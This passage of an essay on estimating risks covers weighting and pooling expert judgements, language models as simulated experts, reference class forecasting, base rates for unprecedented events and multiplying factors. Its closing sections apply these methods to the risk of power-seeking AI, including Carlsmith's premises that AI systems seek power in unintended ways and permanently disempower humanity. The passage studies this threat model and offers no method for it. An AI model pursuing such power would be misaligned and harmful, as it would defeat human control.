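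Critics have also questioned how well performance weights do out of sample. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later analysis of 40 studies by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. If one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, they deserve equal weight after equal numbers of heads and tails. Removing one tail raises the first expert's weight to 80%, so the combined forecast for that tail drops from 50% to 32%. Removing a head lowers the forecast for that head by the same amount. This bias is real, but it does not show how much better performance weights would have done in a fair test.

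*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early validation studies judged the weights with the same formula and the same questions that had produced them. Splitting the questions avoids reusing them, but the formula is still the same. Results on other measures are mixed. In an earlier out-of-sample analysis, performance weights gave a median closer to the truth than equal weights did in 74% of 75 million predictions. But Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts and graded them with a standard score for percentiles. Weights with an optimized cutoff did little or no better than equal weights. Weights with no cutoff lowered the error score by 13–19% in most of the simulations, which suggests that the cutoff discards useful opinions.

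Calleo's main criticism is that seed questions are often not independent. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would make every expert miss many of them at once. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three such studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figure depends heavily on how one models the dependence. If the ten questions in the table above carried only as much information as six independent ones, the score in the last row would be 0.03 instead of 0.002. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one of them still received 98% of the weight. Hanea and Nane advise using equal weights when the whole panel scores this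 low.

Seed questions also take up experts' time, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes, and Hanea and Nane would like at least 15. Equal weighting doesn't require any seed questions. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, added Cooke's weights to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that the weights can improve the result but aren't guaranteed to. Even an analyst who plans to use equal weights can learn from a few seed questions whether the panel as a whole is overconfident.

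### The pooling rule can decide the answer

The choice of mean can matter as much as the choice of experts, as with the three experts who put a risk at 0.01%, 1% and 30%. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of some attack at 20% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. The other common rule takes the geometric mean (here, the square root of the product) of the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The two experts' odds are 0.25 and 0.001. Their geometric mean is 0.0158, which converts back to a probability of about 1.6%. The arithmetic mean is more than six times as high.

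Analysts combine experts' estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, because the geometric means of the probabilities that an event will and won't happen may not add up to 100%. If one expert says 1% and another says 99%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10% for the event happening and about 10% for it not happening. Using odds gives 50% for each.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts has the right model and nobody can tell which. The chance of an attack is then half of 20% plus half of 0.1%, or about 10%. The mean also suits calculations of expected harm, because averaging the probabilities gives the same result as averaging the experts' estimates of expected harm. But the lower estimate has almost no effect. If the second expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be about 10%.

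The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Suppose a report arrives that is ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Both experts should multiply their odds by ten, which raises their probabilities to 71% and 1%, with an arithmetic mean of 36%. But an analyst who averaged their original estimates to 10% and then applied the same evidence would get 53%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is about 14% in either order. Statisticians call a method with this property "externally Bayesian". However, one extremely low estimate can greatly lower the result. If the second expert's original estimate were one in a million, the geometric mean before the report would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. If it were zero, the result would be zero whatever the other expert said.

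There is some evidence on which kind of rule produces overconfidence, though it comes from whole distributions, not single probabilities. Colson and Cooke report that averaging experts' percentiles failed the basic calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies, while simple averages of the experts' probability distributions failed in only one. Averaging percentiles concentrates probability where the experts agree even more than geometric averaging does. This is a reason to be wary of the lower figure when two experts disagree by a factor of 200, but it doesn't prove that 10% is right. It is better to publish both figures and the individual answers.

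### What seed questions cannot test

Analysts cannot easily use the Classical Model to settle a disagreement between probabilities of 20% and 0.1%. Its major applications have all involved continuous quantities, such as centimetres of sea-level rise. Hanea and Nane mention a version for probabilities of events, but analysts seldom use it, and it needs many more seed questions.

A bigger problem is the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about the near future in the same subject, and accept past facts from a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. Analysts sometimes have no better option. In one elicitation about a parasite new to a species of oyster, they had to ask about other combinations of parasite and oyster. For an event that has never happened, such as the release of an engineered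 pandemic virus, they could ask about past outbreaks or laboratory accidents. A good score on these questions would show that an expert can give sensible ranges for things people have measured, but not that the expert knows how often someone will try something new. Skill may not transfer even between closely related tasks. Two studies found that experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depend on each other.

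Seed questions also reveal very little about how well an expert estimates small probabilities. The outermost bins in Cooke's format hold 5% each, so ten questions give only a rough check on whether one-in-twenty surprises happen too often. An expert could pass and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about a one-in-10,000 event. A bad score is more informative than a good one. If an expert's 90% intervals miss six answers out of ten, readers have good reason to doubt that expert's confident claim about something harder.

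### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. They tried replacing the experts with language models. Five copies of a model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and another copy summarizes their answers between rounds. Murray and colleagues also ran a simulated Delphi alongside their human one.

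Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on questions with known answers, asking how often various AI agents succeeded on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The panel saw the results of all the agents but one and had to estimate the missing figure. For one of the three sets, only one of that agent's results was missing. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets, so the models were using what they knew about the agents. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

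The simulated experts' plausible ranges were less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Letting the panel confer made the answers more similar, but not necessarily more accurate. In one study, before seeing the summary, different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. Afterwards, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points, but the second was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel of five. Running several models gives a better idea of the real uncertainty.

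The simulated panels were often close to human ones. On a question about whether attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed by nearly 17. The gaps widened on questions that required more extrapolation. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

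One benefit of a simulated panel is that it is easy to rerun. When both models gave oddly low figures for ransom payments, their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the typical payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question was only about the typical payment. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, and most of the gap disappeared. An analyst could use a simulated panel this way to find ambiguous questions before taking up human experts' time.

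*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists other problems with simulated experts: bias towards situations well represented in their training data, inconsistency between models, and the difficulty of checking estimates when nobody knows the true answer. Success on the cybersecurity tasks, like a good score on seed questions, may not carry over to events without precedent. Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence that an estimate is right, because the models have learned from much of the same literature and may share the experts' mistakes.

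## Estimating from reference classes and base rates

A common mistake, which every expert on a panel can make, is to think only about the case at hand. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. As Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

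For his original estimate, the expert took the inside view, thinking about this team's plan, its resources and the obstacles ahead. For his later answer, he took the outside view, ignoring those details and looking at what happened in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The base rate is the share of the class that had a given outcome. In his account in *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman calls the resulting forecast a baseline prediction, which is what you would predict about a case if you knew only its category.

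Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that neglecting base rates is perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. Part of the reason is that a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too unlikely to plan for individually. If a project faces 50 independent problems with a 3% chance each, the chance of at least one is 78%. A planner would have to think of all 50 to reach that figure, but the record of past projects already includes the effects of such problems.

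### From a class to a number

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a three-step procedure called reference class forecasting. He and the consultancy Cowi worked out the figures for British transport projects.

1. Choose the class. It has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the present case. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding projects with valid data is the hardest part and takes the longest.
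2. Build the distribution of outcomes. Among 172 road projects, half cost at least 15% more than the estimate, a fifth at least 32% more and a tenth at least 45% more.
3. Place the present case in the distribution. Without evidence to the contrary, it counts as a typical member of the class.

A road builder with an estimate of £100 million would therefore set aside £115 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £132 million for an 80% chance. The method moves the forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widens the credible interval towards the spread of the class.

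The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had added 25% to their base estimate of £255 million for contingency and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup used the reference class figures for rail instead, which gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The rules allowed a smaller addition if the promoters had strong evidence that they had reduced the risks, but Arup found their case weak. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) applies the same standard generally, requiring an unbiased inside view either to match the outside view or to come with clear evidence of why the project is different.

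### Did the method work?

The UK made reference class forecasting mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared overruns before and after. An earlier Treasury review of 50 large public projects found an average overrun of 38%. The average was 5% for 39 transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019.

Much of that fall may come from differences in the projects and their budgets rather than from better forecasting. The earlier 50 were public projects of many kinds, while 35 of the later 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways or bridges. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included contingency, so adding money to a budget reduces the overrun even if the final cost stays the same. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reports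 that 202 UK roads cost 20% more on average than estimates with no contingency. Had their budgets been 15% higher, the average overrun would have been about 4% (1.20 / 1.15 = 1.04), close to the 4.7% average for the roads in Park's sample. The close match is partly luck, since the 202 roads come from several decades and their average leaves out extreme cases. Even so, larger budgets could explain nearly the whole result for roads, even if the roads were no cheaper to build.

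The method is meant to add this kind of padding. If projects usually cost 20% more than planners say, a realistic budget is about 20% higher than their estimate. The padding becomes a problem if it is larger than necessary, or if builders spend the reserve because it is there, as Flyvbjerg warned they might. The forecast would then look accurate because it had raised the cost. Detecting this would require comparing the final costs of similar roads under each system, since a before-and-after comparison of overruns cannot show it.

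Estimates may also have improved everywhere, so Park compared Britain with the United States. US planners used simulations to set budgets for 68 transport projects over the same period. Those budgets should have been enough 70% of the time but were enough only 53% of the time. The British budgets should have been enough half the time and were enough 62% of the time. This comparison is better evidence than the fall from 38% to 5%, though the two countries differ in other ways. Both samples leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. The cost of individual British projects was still very hard to predict, ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

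There are clearer signs of excessive padding in Australia. In *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) compared the results of a state road authority, which set its contingencies within ranges based on past projects, with those of two other samples. One was of construction companies that probably added a fixed percentage, and the other was of water projects whose estimators had modelled the risk of each component separately.

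| Method | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges based on past projects | 36 | 9.7% under budget | 14.5 points |
| Fixed percentage | 38 | 3.9% over budget | 10.1 points |
| Risks modelled by component | 11 | 3.5% under budget | 6.0 points |

Three-quarters of the road projects stayed within budget. Liu and colleagues consider the authority's figures an improvement on the average overrun of about 35% in earlier studies, but they warn that persistent underspending ties up money that could have paid for other projects. The authority's average error was further from zero than that of the companies using a fixed percentage. But the companies' figures came from questionnaires that only 41 of 200 project managers returned, and managers of failed projects may have been less willing to reply. One team made all the estimates for the water projects.

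*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost from spending and progress so far. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes the test as covering a single construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, from construction in general down to the finishing of offices. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate method for both cost and time, but only when the class was similar enough to the project. One project cannot show how often the method is the most accurate, although a later study by the same researchers found the same ranking on 23 projects.

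The review also covers less favourable results. Iceland's road authority had little to gain because its forecasts were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A correction based on the class average raises the cost estimate for every dam, including those that would have come in on budget.

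### One case, several classes

Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the one we choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have often treated it as fatal to the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that calling a patient's probability of recovery the doctor's degree of belief does not settle which facts about the patient should determine it.

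The gap between the answers from different reference classes matters to someone estimating the size of a risk. Suppose the UK plans a railway tunnel with a base estimate of £1 billion. An estimator could defend using any of at least three reference classes from the 2020 update of the British transport figures.

| Class | Projects | Average overrun | Overrun that 80% of projects stay within | Expected cost |
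|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, worldwide | 355 | 30% | 60% | £1.30 billion |
| Rail, UK | 18 | 39% | 68% | £1.39 billion |
| Bridges and tunnels, UK | 6 | 60% | 107% | £1.60 billion |

The expected overrun doubles from the top row to the bottom. The average for UK bridges and tunnels is fragile because it comes from only six projects, even though that class may seem the most relevant. If one of the six had overrun by 150%, removing it would lower the average from 60% to 42%. The update suggests 20 to 30 similar projects for a robust class, and neither UK class in the table has that many. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects with the same trade-off. Matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate, but it left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

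One compromise is to pull the average of a small class towards that of a larger one:

estimate = (n × small-class average + k × large-class average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of projects in the small class, and k is the number of such projects that would count as much evidence as the large-class average. Bridges and tunnels worldwide overran by 28% on average. If that average counts as much as six UK projects, the estimate for the tunnel is 44%, and if it counts as much as 20, the estimate is 35%. An analyst with data on many small classes can estimate k from how much their averages differ. An analyst with data on only one or two has to choose k by judgement, and it is then more honest to publish the figure for each class as well as the blend.

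### Events that have never happened

A base rate of zero is rarely a sensible estimate. Suppose a type of disaster has not happened in 50 years of records, and assume that the risk is the same every year and the years are independent. Three common formulas turn this record into a number.

- Laplace's rule of succession estimates the annual risk as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of events in n years. With no events in 50 years, that is 1/52, or about 1.9%.
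- The Jeffreys estimate is (k + 0.5) / (n + 1). Here it gives 0.5/51, or about 1%.
- The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n, which is 6%. It comes from asking how high the annual risk p could be if 50 quiet years still had a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives 5.8%.

The answers differ by a factor of six although the evidence is the same. The upper bound is higher because it is the highest risk that the record fails to rule out at the 5% level, whereas Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate are best guesses. Those two differ because they start from different assumptions about the annual risk. Before the record is considered, Laplace's rule treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys estimate gives more weight to values near 0 or 100%. Laplace's assumption implies about a 50% chance of at least one disaster in the next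 50 years, and Jeffreys' implies about 29%.

Fifty years without a disaster are good evidence against a high annual risk but do little to show which low figure is right. If the annual risk were 10%, the chance of 50 quiet years would be about 0.5%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 95%, and at 0.001% it would be 99.95%. The record therefore barely favours 0.001% over 0.1%, although 0.1% is a hundred times as high. Estimators who have other grounds for expecting a disaster about once in 1,000 years should not raise their estimate to the 1.9% that Laplace's rule gives. If those grounds are as informative as 1,000 years of records with one event, adding 50 quiet years gives 1/1,050, which is still about 0.1%.

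The record is weaker evidence if the risk has been growing. If the risk has risen by 10% a year, the disaster was much less likely 40 years ago than it is now, so its absence then is little evidence about next year. When we add up the past risks as fractions of next year's, the 50 quiet years count as only about ten at the new level, and the upper bound rises from 6% to about 26%. If the cause has existed for only five years, the other 45 are irrelevant. Laplace's rule then gives 1/7, or 14%, and the exact upper bound is 45%.

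A past without a disaster can also mislead if nobody would have survived to record one. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets where the annual risk of a disaster that kills everyone is 1%, and another 1,000 where it is 0.01%. After 50 years, about 605 of the first group and 995 of the second still have inhabitants, and none of them has any record of such a disaster. People disagree about how much the survivors should discount their record, because survival is itself more likely where the risk is low. Evidence that does not depend on survival avoids this problem. For example, astronomers can count craters on the Moon, which would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived.

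### Adjusting for a new cause

When something new changes the risk, the base rate from before it appeared can serve as the baseline risk, and the estimator multiplies it by a risk ratio. If the new cause is present in only a fraction f of cases, the overall risk becomes:

new risk = base rate × (1 + f × (risk ratio − 1))

Suppose the base rate of attacks is 1% a year, and a new tool makes an attack five times as likely in the 20% of cases where attackers use it. The new risk is 1% × (1 + 0.2 × 4), or 1.8% a year. If attackers use the tool in every case, the risk is 5%.

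The multiplier is often much less certain than the base rate, because past cases can be counted but the new cause has little or no record. Suppose we are 90% confident that our base rate is within a factor of three of the true value, and that our multiplier is within a factor of five. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, we can be 90% confident that the result is within a factor of seven, and about two-thirds of the variance on that scale comes from the multiplier. Better historical data would help only a little, because even if we knew the base rate exactly, the result could still be wrong by a factor of five.

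Adjusting a base rate also reintroduces the inside view. The Edinburgh promoters in effect judged their tram line less risky than other rail projects. A forecaster who multiplies a base rate by ten because a new technology "changes everything" makes the same kind of adjustment in the other direction. Stating the base rate and the multiplier separately shows readers how much of the estimate comes from past cases. The same advice applies when a base rate is one of many factors in a calculation.

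### Which class does advanced AI belong to?

The choice of reference class matters most when a case may be unlike anything before it. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view can fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record, and that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. People who disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity often disagree first about which reference class to use.

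One side groups AI with other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. Many of them caused accidents, job losses and alarm, but people adapted and none came close to ending humanity. On this view, the burden of proof falls on anyone who says AI is different, as it fell on the promoters in Edinburgh.

The other side says this class leaves out the feature that matters, which is the ability to plan and invent. A system that outperforms people at both would be more like a new, more capable species than like electricity. When a more capable species arrives, the base rate of disaster for the less capable one is high. Many large animals died out after humans reached their continents, and the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, although researchers still argue about the causes.

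Both classes have serious weaknesses. Suppose there have been 20 comparable technologies and none was fatal. Laplace's rule still gives 1/22, or 4.5%, for the next one, and the upper bound is about 14%. The list also could not have included a fatal technology, because nobody would have survived to compile it. The count alone therefore does not show that the risk is negligible, and anyone who thinks it is needs an argument about how AI works or how people would respond to it. The comparison with species suffers from selection too, since extinctions come to mind more easily than the many animals that live alongside humans. It also ignores that humans design, train and test AI systems, which mammoths did not do with the humans who hunted them. Narayanan and Kapoor, as mentioned earlier, reject both kinds of comparison. Other forecasters avoid the choice by extrapolating trends in what AI systems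 can do, but those trends do not show how often ability leads to disaster.

An estimator who is unsure which reference class fits can give each one a weight. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if AI belongs with past technologies and 40% if it belongs with more capable species. With a 5% weight on the species class, the combined risk is 2.1%, and with a 20% weight it is 8.1%. As with the arithmetic mean of two experts' estimates, almost all of the result comes from the higher figure, so it depends mainly on the 40% and the weight given to it. Neither of those numbers comes from counting past cases.

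## Breaking a risk into factors and multiplying

An estimator who has no good reference class for a whole risk may still have evidence about parts of it. Decomposition, or Fermi estimation, uses that evidence. In a recent experiment, four people in an online chatroom estimated the number of steps inside the Obelisk, a monument in Buenos Aires. They guessed that it was 70 metres tall, or about 20 storeys. Ten steps per storey would make 200 and fifteen would make 300, so they settled on 250. The true number is 206.

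Risk analysts do the same with harms. Expected deaths a year from some kind of attack are the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average deaths per success. If the harm requires several events, the factors are probabilities, and each has to assume that the earlier events have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The equation is always true, but it helps only if people can estimate the three numbers on the right better than the one on the left. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) lists the conditions under which they should: the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not strongly correlated. Independent errors partly cancel, but overestimating two of the factors by 20% each makes the product 44% too high.

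### Experiments with factual quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as the amount of tobacco grown in the United States in 1969. Half the students answered directly. The others estimated parts, such as the share of people who smoked and the number of cigarettes they smoked a day, and the researchers did the arithmetic. They then scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate that is five times the true value or a fifth of it scores 5.

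Decomposition did worse than direct estimation in only one of 13 comparisons, and only slightly. It helped most with the hardest questions. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. For the number of American families, which the students could already guess to within about 30–40%, decomposition made almost no difference.

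The researchers had written the breakdowns themselves. In a side test, 11 students who had to devise their own breakdowns did worse on both questions than 11 who were given one. The differences were not statistically significant, but anyone estimating a new risk will also have to devise their own breakdown.

MacGregor and Armstrong tested the limits of the method with 280 people and ten problems. Six of the problems had large answers that people were very unsure about, and four had small answers.

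| Quantity | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| **Median of the six large quantities** | **26.9** | **8.5** |
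| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| **Median of the four small quantities** | **3.4** | **10.5** |

The paper describes the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold. That figure is the median difference between the two error ratios, so the fall from 93.3 to 1.9 counts as 91. The median error ratio fell from about 27 to about 8, a threefold improvement. That is still a lot for a technique that takes so little effort, but on the small quantities the median error roughly tripled.

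Splitting went wrong on the immigration question, for example, because people disagreed as much about each part as about the total. They had to make several hard guesses instead of one. They were even wrong by a factor of about two on the US population, which a real analyst would look up. With only ten problems, the results also depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

Decomposition reduced overconfidence only slightly. People who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. People who broke the question into parts expected 33%, but 9% were.

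Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, tested the method in 60 chatroom groups of four people. They told half the groups to break each question into parts and the other half to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups that broke the questions down made smaller errors, but the effect was modest (0.26 standard deviations). If the errors followed a bell curve, a group that did this would beat one that combined its guesses about 57% of the time.

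In a further experiment, the researchers told all 160 participants to decompose, half of them in groups and half alone. Errors fell by 0.69 standard deviations in the groups and 0.28 among people working alone. No group held a discussion without decomposing, so the groups' larger improvement may have come from talking to other people rather than from decomposing together.

All these experiments tested estimates of factual quantities, not the probability of a future event. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) came closer by asking business students for probabilities for their answers to 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. The indirect probabilities were more accurate, and they were more consistent when the students repeated the exercise. But the students were still judging facts that someone could look up, which is a different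 task from estimating the probability of a chain of future events.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an online essay, looked for tests of whether multiplying probabilities improves yes-or-no forecasts and found hardly anything relevant. It quotes a 2006 review which warns that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if people tire of making so many judgements. The essay suggests that four forecasters could run a small trial in less than six hours, which is surprisingly little effort to test a method that people use to estimate the risk of human extinction.

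### How uncertainty in the factors adds up

Suppose a risk is the product of six factors, and the upper end of each factor's 90% credible interval is 10 times the lower end, for example 0.01 to 0.1. Multiplying the six lower ends, and then the six upper ends, gives a range whose upper end is a million times its lower end. This is far too wide for a 90% interval if the errors are independent, because for the product to be near either end of the range, all six factors would have to be near that end of their own intervals at once.

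The calculation is easier with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Let w be the width of each interval in orders of magnitude, which here is 1. If each factor has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and every pair of factors has correlation ρ on that scale, the width for a product of n factors is:

W = w × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between factors | Width in orders of magnitude | Top of the interval divided by the bottom |
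|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | about 280 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | about 2,900 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | about 38,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 1,000,000 |

Errors in the factors of a risk estimate are often correlated, since the same person usually supplies all the numbers. Someone who overrates the skill of attackers will overestimate the chance that they acquire a weapon, the chance that it works and the damage it does. Even a weak correlation matters, because with six factors its effect adds up across 15 pairs.

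When one factor is much more uncertain than the others, it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the product. If five factors each span a factor of 2 and the sixth spans a factor of 1,000, the product spans a factor of about 1,200 when the errors are independent. Pinning down the first five exactly would narrow that only to 1,000. Analysts tend to refine the factors they have data on rather than the most uncertain one, which makes the model look more rigorous but barely reduces the uncertainty of the answer.

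### Why multiplying best guesses can mislead

Many estimators skip the intervals and multiply one best guess per factor. The result depends on what they mean by a best guess. If it is the median, the product can be far below the mean, which is the figure needed for expected harm. For the six factors above, the mean of the product is about 4.3 times the product of the medians if the errors are independent, and about 6,800 times if they are perfectly correlated. (The gap is smaller when the factors are probabilities, because they cannot exceed 100%.)

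Multiplying the factors' means gives the right mean for their product when the factors are independent, but it can give badly wrong answers to other questions. The best-known example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. People usually estimate how many civilizations to expect with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins.

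*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates the problem with a simplified example. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each factor, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations. The chance that it has none is around 4 in 10⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

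They then drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the factors, and repeated this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. About 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The mean number of civilizations was still 100, but the median was only about 9, because a small share of draws with several high factors accounted for most of the mean. Multiplying the best guesses gave the right mean but underestimated the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

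For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges gave a mean of 27 million civilizations in our galaxy and a median of 0.32. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy was about 52%. That figure depends heavily on their judgement that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by some 200 orders of magnitude, which a critic could call excessive. But when they randomly combined other scientists' published guesses for each factor, the probability was still 30%.

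The lesson applies when the answer depends on the whole distribution and not only on its mean. The chance of an empty galaxy is one example, because it is not proportional to the expected number of civilizations. The chance that losses will exceed an insurer's reserves is another. For a bet on whether a single catastrophe will happen, only the mean probability matters, so a wider distribution with the same mean does not make the catastrophe any less likely.

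Using the same approach as Sandberg and colleagues, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. That figure was a geometric mean of odds, and a reader pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the same simulated results was 9.65%. To show why the difference matters for bets, the reader gave an example in which the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At the arithmetic mean of 25%, the bet is worth $5 on average. A gambler who used the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 9%, would wrongly refuse it. Bates replied that the point was the distribution rather than either average, because it showed that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. That would matter to someone who could pay for research into which situation we are in before deciding what to do.

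### Carlsmith's six premises

Bates was reworking the best-known decomposition of AI risk. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true. The right-hand column gives the answers of a group of superforecasters in May 2023, from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

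| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
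| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations seemed most salient. In a May 2022 note in the paper, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

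Small changes to the premises are enough to double the estimate. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives about 10%. Few readers would notice the difference between the two lists, and no evidence available in 2021 could have settled which was right. Quoting 5.1%, or even 5%, without the range would therefore be false precision.

The breakdown is more useful for locating disagreement. The superforecasters' product is about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's, although they gave higher probabilities to the first three premises. The product of those three is 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. The product of the last three, which concern how much damage the systems do and how bad the outcome would be, is 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. Arguing about when advanced AI will arrive would therefore do little to bring the two sides together.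 Carlsmith also regards the final premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record is not much of a qualification.

### Do long chains make risks look too small?

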